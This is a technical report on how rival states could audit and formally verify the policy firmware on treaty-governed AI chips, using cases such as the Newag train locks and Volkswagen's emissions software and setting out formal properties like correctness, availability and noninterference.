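# Auditing and Formally Verifying the Policy Code on Treaty-Governed AI Chips

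## What the policy code does and why a rival would distrust it

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would put a small processor, here called the governor, beside or inside every advanced AI chip. The governor would check the chip's use against rules that states have negotiated, or enforce those rules. Its program, here called the policy code, would apply each rule to produce a verdict, a report or a restriction. No state has yet deployed such a device under a treaty.

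The idea addresses an old problem in arms control. States hesitate to limit themselves without assurance that their competitors are doing the same, and the inspections needed to provide it could expose military and commercial secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that a trusted third party could in principle inspect everything and report only its conclusions, but that an institution that all the major powers trust would be extremely hard to find. They propose using a device as the third party instead.

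A state would accept governors on its own chips, or believe the reports from a rival's chips, only if it could check for itself that the policy code does what the parties agreed and nothing more. Auditing and formal verification can both help with this. In an audit, experts read and test the code. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that the code meets a precise statement of what it should do, and a computer program checks the proof step by step.

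### Chips, code and signatures

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Developers link thousands of them in a data centre to train one large model. A chip's circuits can't be changed after manufacture, but what they do at any moment depends on code.

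Firmware is the code that starts a device and runs its basic functions, underneath the software that users see. Several components of a single AI chip typically have their own firmware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The policy code would also be firmware, stored on the governor.

Programmers write firmware as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then translates the source into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. The governor runs only the binary, which is slow and difficult to review by eye because the translation drops the names and comments that made the source readable.

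This report refers repeatedly to two tools from cryptography. The first, a cryptographic hash, is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find two files that share a hash. Two states can therefore check that their copies of a large program are identical by comparing a few dozen characters, although this does not show them what the program does.

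A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed that exact message. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. Signatures also control which code a device will run. Petrie and Aarne explain that devices with a feature called Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which gives whoever holds the signing key a good deal of power over every such device in the world.

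### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed design for a governor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept. Petrie and colleagues set it out in a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. They call the governor the guarantee processor.

In this design, the governor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, along with some of the chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign what goes out. Governors on different chips can exchange signed messages to jointly support a claim about a computation spread over thousands of chips. For example, they could support a developer's claim that it trained a model with fewer than a certain number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact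 number to the recipient.

A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the governor. If someone tries to open or interfere with it, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key with which the governor signs its reports. The system could optionally also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response entirely separate from the governor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and use it as an off switch.

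The governor has two uses. In the milder one, the chip's owner uses it to verify a claim. The governor reports what the chip has done, and other states decide how to respond. In the stronger one, the governor enforces a set of rules and blocks any computation that breaks them. The parties could give the power to write and change those rules to the chip's owner alone, to a quorum of states, or to some body in between.

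The choice between verifying and enforcing affects the enclosure as well as the code. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that tampering leaves evidence, so that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. A guarantee about future use needs more, because a state that no longer minds being caught could break the governor and keep using the chip. They therefore want an enclosure that, in this case, disables the chip before the attacker gets through.

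Among the 25 design requirements in *Technical Options*, three concern backdoors, meaning concealed ways to watch or control a device:

- The device must contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control.
- It must contain no intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees.
- Third parties must be able to verify that the system is operating as expected.

The requirement about surveillance and control protects the state whose chips carry the device, while the one about intentional flaws protects everyone else from that state or from whichever insider planted the flaw. Third-party verification concerns what outsiders can find out. Without it, even a governor with no backdoors could be worthless between rivals, because neither could tell that it had none.

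The governor's location affects how easily outsiders can audit it. Petrie and Aarne consider reprogramming components already on AI chips, which would be quicker than building new hardware, but they warn that auditors may find it harder to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip works as intended. Integrating the governor deeply into a new chip would make it harder to disable but also harder to audit. As a compromise, they suggest a dedicated block within the chip, with a published design.

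*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares flexHEG with two other ways to meter a chip's work. One spreads thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip, and the other adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. Ansari judges the counters weakest against a determined adversary because they were designed for debugging. FlexHEG's single enclosed governor is easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered circuits, but it creates a single point of failure. It also helps an auditor, because most of what matters is in one program on one processor.

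None of this is close to deployment. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as plausible but without working prototypes, and finds that the mechanisms treaties would need most are also the least mature. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they expect governors built into new chips to take much longer. They estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work until such chips displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. They suggest retrofitted devices as a faster route.

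### One rule as an example

The rest of this discussion uses one small rule as an example. Suppose states agree to limit the size of any one computation, or job, on their AI chips. The policy code allows any job that links at most 4,096 chips, and it returns a signed yes or no. The number is illustrative, but Petrie and colleagues include a maximum cluster size among the simple baseline rules a governor might apply.

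Checking a job takes four steps. The data centre's operator submits a request naming the chips the job would link. The governors on those chips exchange signed messages to confirm that they belong to the group. The policy code counts the members and compares the count with 4,096. It then signs the answer, together with a number identifying the request, and sends it out. If the parties have agreed only to verify, the answer goes to the other states as a report. If they have agreed to enforce, the governor also opens the connections between the chips if the answer is yes and keeps them closed if it is no.

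Any competent programmer could write the comparison in one line, but it is hard to show that the rest of the code, which handles requests, messages and keys, adds nothing to what the comparison does.

### What each side fears

The inspected party is the state whose chips carry the governor, and the inspecting party is the state that relies on the governor's reports. They have opposite reasons to worry about hidden functionality, which is any behaviour of the policy code that the parties did not agree to.

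The inspected party's first fear is that the code contains a kill switch, a function that stops a chip from working on command or under a set condition. In the example, a few extra instructions could make the code return "no" for every request after a certain date or after a certain message arrives. If the governor enforces the rule, this would halt a country's largest AI projects all at once, perhaps during a crisis. If the governor only verifies compliance, the chips would keep running, but the same instructions would produce a stream of false accusations.

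An enforcing governor is itself a kill switch, because its agreed purpose is to stop certain jobs. A ban on kill switches would therefore not resolve the inspected party's distrust. Petrie and colleagues would also allow the parties to make firmware updates compulsory, with the governor blocking any chip that misses one. The inspected party needs to know that the chip stops under the agreed conditions and no others.

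It also fears spying. The governor reads everything that enters and leaves the chip, which may include the design of an unreleased model or the data of a military project. The agreed output is one signed word, but hidden functionality could add more to the message, for instance by encoding a few bits of secret data in a field that ought to be random.

The inspecting party fears that the code might exempt chips with certain serial numbers from the count, so that a job on 40,000 chips is reported as a job on 4,000. Every report would still carry a valid signature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a state trying to break rules on AI development by tampering would have to compromise a large number of devices. An exemption in the common policy code would make that tampering unnecessary, because the code is already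 on every device.

In most agreements each state would both inspect and be inspected, so each would have all of these fears. Each may also have helped design the device, and a designer has the best opportunity to hide something in it. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside cryptographers could examine both designs, which suggests that publishing a design would not by itself reassure a suspicious state.

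One possible solution is for each side to build the device that restrains the other. Aarne and Petrie think this is promising for the enclosures, because bloc A would build those around bloc B's chips and vice versa, and each would have good reason to make them strong. They reject the idea for the governors. If bloc A built the governors on bloc B's chips, it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict those chips in ways bloc B never accepted. Having the rival build the governor removes the risk of an exemption but increases the risk of a kill switch, so somebody still has to check the code.

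### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

These fears have already arisen without a treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains.

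In the statement that TRT World (2025) quotes, the regulator cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and remarks by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It relied on these American statements and did not describe any such function that its own engineers had found in an H20.

An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Nvidia then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the post appeared in English and Chinese and also urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking and disabling features, arguing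 that these would be a gift to hackers. The denial may well be true, but a regulator that distrusts Nvidia gains little from the company's word about its own proprietary product.

The American proposals have since moved much closer to law. The main one is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips into China, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025 (Reuters, *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A draft from that July directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July 2026 its backers expected it to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence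 bill, along with two other chip measures (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Within days, Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Whether the tracking would work is also in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia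 did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States, the firms that rent out its chips, to use its monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence against smuggling.

In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that spying allegations around Nvidia made the bill more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The package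 had not become law by 4 December. If it does, the Commerce Department will have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

Location tracking falls well short of a kill switch, but Foster has wanted to go further from the start. The plan Foster described to Reuters in 2025 (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*) would also have prevented chips without a proper export licence from booting up. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. A Chinese official had reason to worry in 2025 that American chips might one day be subject to remote control.

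The parties to a treaty would in one respect be in a harder position than Nvidia, which could deny that any controlling function existed. The signatories would all know that the governor exists and can report on a chip or stop it, so they would have to show the limits of its powers.

### From the agreed rule to the silicon

Showing that means following the rule through every form it takes on its way into a working device. There are six of them, and hidden functionality can enter at any step from one to the next:

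1. **The agreed rule.** This is the treaty text, in the language of diplomats: no job may link more than 4,096 chips.
2. **The specification.** This is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the policy code must do and must not do. It has to settle questions that the treaty text can leave vague, such as whether two groups of 4,096 chips that exchange results once a day are running one job or two.
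3. **The source code.** Programmers write it to meet the specification, and reviewers from both sides can read it. An exemption could be in plain view here and still escape them.
4. **The binary.** The compiler produces it from the source. If the compiler is faulty or dishonest, the binary can contain behaviour that nobody wrote in the source.
5. **The loaded code.** This is whatever a particular governor, in a particular data centre, has in its memory today. It may be the binary that the parties approved, an older version with a known flaw, or something else altogether.
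6. **The silicon.** The governor's circuits execute the loaded code. If someone altered their design or their manufacture, they may not execute it faithfully, even when every instruction is the right one.

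## How hidden functions work in firmware and why testing misses them

A hidden function usually has two parts. The trigger is the condition that sets it off, and the payload is what it then does. Until the trigger occurs, the device behaves as its documentation describes.

Firmware constantly checks conditions, such as whether the chip is too hot or whether a message has arrived, so one more check doesn't stand out. A hidden function's trigger can use only what the device can sense, but the governor would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, and Petrie and Aarne also want it to keep accurate time. The governor needs both abilities for its agreed work, and a hidden function could use them too.

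### Disabling, leaking and exempting

A disabling function is a hidden kill switch. A date, a secret message, a location, a certain number of hours of use, or the absence of an expected message could trigger it. Petrie and Aarne describe a disclosed version of the last of these, in which firmware lets a chip keep running only if the manufacturer or a regulator authorises it from time to time. Whoever issues the authorisations can then halt the chips by withholding them. Instead of stopping a chip completely, a disabling function could make it run a fifth slower, for example, or make occasional errors, so that it looked faulty.

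A leaking function sends out data that the parties did not agree to release. It might run all the time, or wait for a request that contains a secret number. Every verdict stays correct and the chip runs at full speed, so the owner has no breakdown to investigate. The function can leak as little as one bit per signed report, which is enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 256 reports.

An exempting function leaves some chips or jobs out of the rule. Its trigger might be a range of serial numbers, or a mark in the request that only one party knows how to make. The trigger might also be an inspection, in which case the code follows the rule when it detects a test and breaks it the rest of the time.

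The first use of a disabling function reveals it, but by then the damage is done. Functions that leak information or grant exemptions can run undetected for years.

### The Newag trains

The best-documented disabling function of recent years was in Polish trains. In 2017 the manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. In 2021 the railway invited bids for a major overhaul. According to *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), a white paper that gives Newag's side of the affair, Newag bid and lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), with price as the only criterion.

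SPS then found that the trains would not start. The trade outlet RailTarget reports that when the workshop brought in a working Impuls to tow one of them away, the working train stopped too. Another stopped in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation mentioned no such system. SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

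The researchers copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and decompiled it, which means that they turned the binary back into something a programmer can read. They examined 29 trains belonging to several operators and found locks in 24. They and the operators reported several conditions under which trains stopped working:

- **Place.** Some trains locked when satellite positioning put them in areas that matched the sites of independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy NEWAG nie cichnie* gives the period as 10 days.
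- **Standing still.** Another condition was 21 days without moving, as Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports.
- **Distance.** Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* mentions trains that would not start after travelling a million kilometres.
- **Date.** One train, number 31WE-015, locks on 21 November, unlocks on 1 December, locks again on 21 December and unlocks on 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

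The odd date pattern in 31WE-015 is probably due to a bug in the lock itself. A program intended to check for "from 21 November onwards" would behave in exactly this way if it compared the day and the month separately.

Ordinary acceptance tests would not have found any of this, because they don't involve leaving a new train in a competitor's workshop for ten days. Woźniak explains that the controllers keep their program in one memory and their settings in another. The researchers freed most trains by changing a few stored settings rather than the program, since a modified program would have needed fresh certification before the trains could legally run. They left 31WE-015 unrepaired for this reason. Two devices with identical code can therefore behave differently, and a check that covers only a governor's program would miss the difference.

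In the white paper, Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business, and that unreliable trains would damage its reputation and lose it orders. It blames SPS for taking on work without the necessary software licence, and attributes "anomalies" in the trains to hacking. Newag's spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code the company has contains no locking function, and passed on a theory that the hackers' own changes had made the trains "go crazy".

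Newag's lawsuit contradicts that theory. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that the company sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw, alleging defamation and gross copyright infringement. It is seeking almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. But Woźniak found that the suit says the researchers installed no modified software. Newag had a legal reason to say so, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors in it. Newag argues that the researchers corrected nothing and so can't rely on the ruling.

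At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. The suit was still pending in July 2025. Prosecutors in Kraków have also taken over a criminal investigation into the locks.

The evidence that the locks existed is strong. The researchers used their analysis to free the trains, and Poland's national computer emergency response team judged their conclusions trustworthy. Who wrote the locks is still disputed. The choice of locations suggests someone who wanted the work to go back to Newag, but that is an inference from motive. The spokesperson's statement about the source code would not settle the dispute even if it were true, because the trains ran a binary that somebody could have built from different source. The researchers are in court for having read the code at all, so a treaty that lets states inspect each other's governors would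 have to give inspectors an explicit right to read the code.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had an exempting function that recognised tests. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that detected this procedure from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

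About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and regulators had approved them for sale based on their test results. Repeating the official test more often, or more carefully, would only have produced more passing results. The software came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published their figures in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a supposed repair. The company admitted what the software was for only when American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

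The same year, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the engine firmware itself. They searched about 900 firmware images with automated tools and found a potential cheating function in more than 400 of them, covering eight years of production. Reading the binaries therefore worked on a large scale once someone knew what to look for. The function would have been harder to spot beforehand, because the engine documentation gave the condition that detected the test an innocent name related to engine noise.

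Policy code could recognise an inspection in similar ways, such as from a burst of artificial requests or from a governor that had never been connected to a large cluster. Inspectors could make this harder by sending test requests that look just like real ones. They could also do what the West Virginia researchers did and measure something the software doesn't control. A job on 40,000 chips uses far more electricity than a job on 4,000, whatever number appears in the signed report. But a power meter is cruder than an exhaust analyser, because inspectors can't easily use it to tell one job on 40,000 chips from ten separate jobs on 4,000 each.

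### Remote access in buses and solar inverters

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, took two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined their electronics. One came from the Chinese company Yutong and the other from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus's battery and power-supply controls over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, use this connection to stop the bus. The VDL model could not receive updates remotely.

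The test showed that Yutong had the means to stop a bus. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so, or that the software contained a function for it, and it found that the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Yutong said that it obeys local law and uses vehicle data only for maintenance and improvement. Remote updates are common in modern vehicles, and most buyers want them, but they can change a bus's code after it has been tested, so a clean test today is weak evidence of what code the bus will run next month.

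The allegation about solar inverters is more serious but rests on weaker public evidence. Inverters convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid, and many have a documented internet connection for maintenance. In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices, including cellular radios, not listed in the product documents. Such a radio could bypass the firewalls that utilities use to block contact with the manufacturer. Reuters named no manufacturers and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington rejected the story as a smear.

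If the story is right, the radios fully qualify as undocumented access, but they can't be called a kill switch until someone finds code that uses them as one. Outsiders have been no more able to check this account than they were to check the Chinese regulator's suspicions about Nvidia's H20. Ruter's result is more useful to a sceptic, because any operator with the same model of bus can repeat the test.

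### The arithmetic of random tests

Inspectors could find some hidden functions by testing much more thoroughly than the buyers of cars and trains do. If the only input to the example rule were the number of chips in a job, a machine that ran a billion tests a second could try every job size up to ten million chips in a hundredth of a second. If the testers could also set the governor's clock, they could try every day of the next century in about 36,500 runs.

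Hidden functions are hard to find by testing when an input has very many possible values, such as the number that identifies each request. Suppose that number is 128 bits long, which allows 2^128 values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the code gives the right answer for all of them except one, for which it approves a job of any size.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a billion random tests a second for a year make about 3.2 × 10^16 tests. The chance that one of them hits the trigger is

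3.2 × 10^16 ÷ 3.4 × 10^38 ≈ 10^-22.

A million such machines would raise the chance of finding the trigger to about 10^-16. Trying every value on one machine would take about 10^22 years, and the universe is a little over 10^10 years old. The person who planted the trigger knows the value, so they can activate the hidden function with one request.

Each extra bit in a trigger doubles the number of values testers have to try. At the same speed, they could try every 32-bit number in about four seconds, but every 64-bit number would take them 585 years. A trigger can also combine several conditions, such as a date, a place and a number, and testers then have to get all of them right at once.

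Besides trying random inputs, good testers can record which instructions the processor executes during the tests and then examine those that never ran. This would probably expose a clumsy trigger. But legitimate firmware also contains a lot of code that seldom runs, such as routines for rare hardware faults, and someone has to review all of it to decide what belongs there. A planted function might also share its instructions with ordinary functions, so that none are left unexecuted. In either case, the testers are now reading the governor's code instead of judging it by its outputs.

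### Planted bugs that look like mistakes

Anyone who finds the coordinates of a rival's workshop in a train's software knows that something is wrong. A more careful insider would plant a bug that looks like an ordinary mistake. Some bugs let anyone who knows about them take control of a device, so planting one gives its author the same power as a backdoor. If a reviewer finds it, the author can call it an accident and fix it, which is believable because programmers make small mistakes constantly.

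A hidden function can take very little code. In November 2003, someone slipped two lines into a copy of the Linux operating system's source code. They looked like a routine check for invalid options, but a single equals sign in place of a double one gave full control of the machine to any program that used those options. Developers noticed the change because the copy no longer matched the project's main records. In 2014, Apple fixed a flaw in its phones and computers in which one repeated line made the software skip a step in confirming that a website was genuine. The repetition may well have been an accident, but a saboteur could have added the same line deliberately.

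The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how well this can work in arms control. The contest, run jointly with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, asked programmers to write a short program for verifying nuclear warheads. The program had to look honest on inspection but accept a fake warhead under certain conditions. The rules favoured entries whose flaw would pass for an innocent error if discovered. The programs were far shorter than any governor's firmware would be.

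Auditors can't determine intent from code alone, because a careless programmer and a malicious one can write the same file. They need other evidence, such as internal emails, a confession or a motive. A good reputation is also a weak guide to intent. The person behind the xz backdoor of 2024 had spent about two years winning the trust of other developers.

This makes one of the flexHEG design requirements hard to apply as it stands. Petrie and Aarne ask that the device contain no intentional security flaws, but an inspector can look only for flaws, not for intent. A treaty would do better to require the repair of every departure from the agreed behaviour, whether or not it was intentional. The parties would then not have to argue about motives over each bug. This would also set a much higher standard, because the code would have to be free of honest mistakes too, at least where a mistake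 could disable a chip, leak data or exempt a job.

### What testing can establish

Testing is still worth doing because it runs the real binary on the real processor and needs no access to the source code. Tests at 4,096 and 4,097 chips would catch the mistake of writing "fewer than" for "at most". Tests can also reveal faults that don't appear in the source, such as a governor that fails when it gets hot.

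If a governor passes N randomly chosen tests without an error, there is 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/N of all such inputs. After the year of testing described above, that bound is about one in 10^16. This is strong evidence against accidental faults, which occur more or less at random. But a governor with the planted trigger also meets the bound easily, because the trigger affects only one input in 3.4 × 10^38, and the person who planted it will choose that input deliberately.

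Testing misses leaks for another reason. Testers check whether the governor's answers are correct, and a leaking governor still answers correctly. To catch the leak, they would have to examine everything else about its output, including details that are supposed to vary.

Someone reading the code doesn't need to find the trigger, because the instructions that respond to it have to be somewhere in the program, even if the secret number never arrives during a test. The reader may still overlook those instructions or take them for a mistake. A formal proof depends less on the reader's attention. It can show that the program answers yes to a valid request exactly when the job links at most 4,096 chips, for all 2^128 request numbers at once, and the attempt to prove this fails if there is a single exception, deliberate or accidental. But a proof covers only the behaviour that somebody has specified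 exactly, so proving that the program enforces the 4,096-chip limit doesn't rule out leaks.

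## Specifying what the code may do and that it does nothing else

Policy code can leak information and still return the correct verdict, so the specification has to state separately that the code does what was agreed and that it does nothing more.

Dalrymple (2025) says in the talk *flexHEG* that such a device must block forbidden computations whatever the owner tries, never spy on the owner even after a firmware update, and stop computations only under openly disclosed policies. The properties of correctness, availability and noninterference express most of these requirements.

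### Correctness and availability

A run is one complete history of the governor, with everything it receives, does and sends, in order. Let R stand for all the runs that the policy code could ever have, including those with strange inputs at inconvenient times. For the 4,096-chip rule, correctness is:

*For every run in R, and every valid request that the governor answers in it:* verdict = yes ⇔ size ≤ 4,096

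The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", and size is the number of chips the job would link. If the code leaves certain serial numbers out of the count, then a job on 40,000 chips gets a yes in some run, and the property is false no matter how rare that run is.

A governor that never answers also satisfies this formula, because the formula covers only answered requests. In *Micro-Policies*, Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues met the same problem when they proved that a processor would enforce certain security rules on every instruction. They point out that a completely inert machine would pass their safety proof but be useless, and they thought it reasonable to test whether the machine was "live enough". Such testing is a sensible check for accidental faults, but not for a kill switch with a secret trigger.

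The inspected party therefore needs a property of its own. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a standard formula for guaranteed service, under which a response eventually follows every request. "Eventually" is too weak for a treaty, since a governor that will answer next century satisfies it. Availability needs a deadline T, which might be ten seconds:

*For every run in R, and every valid request with size ≤ 4,096 made at time t:* the governor allows the job no later than t + T

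A hidden kill switch that refuses every job after a certain date violates this property, because some run contains a small job, submitted after that date, that the governor doesn't allow in time. A limit on the average response time would give much less protection, because the governor could meet it by answering millions of requests immediately while leaving one important job waiting for a month.

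The governor could also allow a job on time but cut its connections an hour later, or forward its data slowly or with errors. The full property must therefore require the governor to keep the connections open and pass data on unaltered, at an agreed speed, until the job ends. The parties will want exceptions for power cuts and broken cables, and each exception needs a condition that both sides can check. Without one, an exception for "maintenance" would let anyone who could declare maintenance stop a job at will.

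### Noninterference

Correctness and availability are each true or false of a single run. Schneider and Lamport call such properties ordinary in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*. To verify one, it is enough to show that every run has it. Checking secrecy requires comparing runs. If a report contains the number 7,302, nobody can tell from that report alone whether the number is random or part of an encryption key. To find out, someone has to change the key, keep everything else the same, and see whether the number changes.

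Noninterference turns this comparison into a definition. Researchers at SRI, an American research institute, developed the theory, which became a basis for verifying military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. In the form that suits a governor:

*For every two runs in R:* same public inputs ⇒ same view from outside

The symbol ⇒ means "implies". The public inputs are whatever the inspecting party already knows or sends, and the view from outside is everything that party can observe. The two runs may differ in any secret, such as the model, the data or the keys. The formula also covers leaks that occur only after a trigger. If a secret number in a request makes the code send out part of a key, two runs with that number but different keys look different from outside.

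The proof rules out leaks only through what the definition of the outside view includes. If the definition includes the contents of messages but not when they leave, the proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing. The definition in Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* has a subtler omission, because it compares only runs that finish. Code could satisfy it and still reveal one secret bit by answering if the bit is 1 and hanging if it is 0. Setting a deadline for refusals as well as approvals would prevent this leak.

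### Controlled release

No useful governor can satisfy strict noninterference, because its verdict depends on the size of the job, which is one of the secrets. If it approves a job on 4,000 chips and refuses one on 5,000, an outside observer can tell the two runs apart. Only a governor that gives every job the same verdict can satisfy the property.

Sabelfeld and Myers weaken the definition by just enough to permit the intended answer. The programmer declares which facts the program may release, and the definition then compares only runs in which those facts are the same. For the example rule, with one request in each run:

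*For every two runs in R:* same public inputs, and the same answer to "is size ≤ 4,096?" ⇒ same view from outside

A job on 3,000 chips must now look exactly like a job on 4,000. If the code is correct, the verdict can't break this rule, because it reveals only the declared fact. The formula restricts the rest of the report, including its length, its spare fields and the number of messages.

One of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples shows why the declared fact must refer to the original secret. A program is allowed to publish the average salary of a company's staff. A dishonest version first overwrites every salary with one employee's salary, so the approved formula publishes that employee's pay. Their definition rejects this version because it allows the program to reveal only the average of the original salaries.

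Cryptography fits this scheme badly. The signature on a report depends on the governor's private key, so the parties would have to declare the signature as something the code may release. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands show that this kind of permission can allow too much. A program allowed to publish the hash of a password can publish the password too and still satisfy the definition, if no other password has the same hash. This is because the definition treats a hash as revealing everything that someone with unlimited computing power could work out from it. In practice, people writing proofs usually assume that the cryptography is sound and prove the rest, so the proof doesn't rule out a backdoor in the cryptography.

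### Finding a secret by halving

A truthful yes-or-no answer can reveal too much if the inspecting party can keep asking questions. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker who can vary the price can find the exact balance, one binary digit at a time.

A governor would have the same weakness if the inspecting party could choose the threshold. Suppose that party knows a job links between 1 and 4,096 chips, and the true number is 3,000. Each time it asks, it sets the threshold at the middle of the remaining range.

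| Question | Threshold | At most this size? | Sizes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | no | 2,049 to 4,096 |
| 2 | 3,072 | yes | 2,049 to 3,072 |
| 3 | 2,560 | no | 2,561 to 3,072 |
| 4 | 2,816 | no | 2,817 to 3,072 |
| 5 | 2,944 | no | 2,945 to 3,072 |
| 6 | 3,008 | yes | 2,945 to 3,008 |
| 7 | 2,976 | no | 2,977 to 3,008 |
| 8 | 2,992 | no | 2,993 to 3,008 |
| 9 | 3,000 | yes | 2,993 to 3,000 |
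| 10 | 2,996 | no | 2,997 to 3,000 |
| 11 | 2,998 | no | 2,999 to 3,000 |
| 12 | 2,999 | no | 3,000 |

Every answer halves the number of possibilities, and 4,096 is 2^12, so 12 answers are always enough to identify the size. A range of a million sizes would need only 20. Each of the governor's answers was true and released only the declared fact for its threshold, so a proof about single answers would not reveal a problem.

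Sabelfeld and Sands suggest asking four questions about any deliberate release of information: what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. For the governor, the parties could fix the threshold in the specification, allow one verdict per job, and release that verdict only in the signed report.

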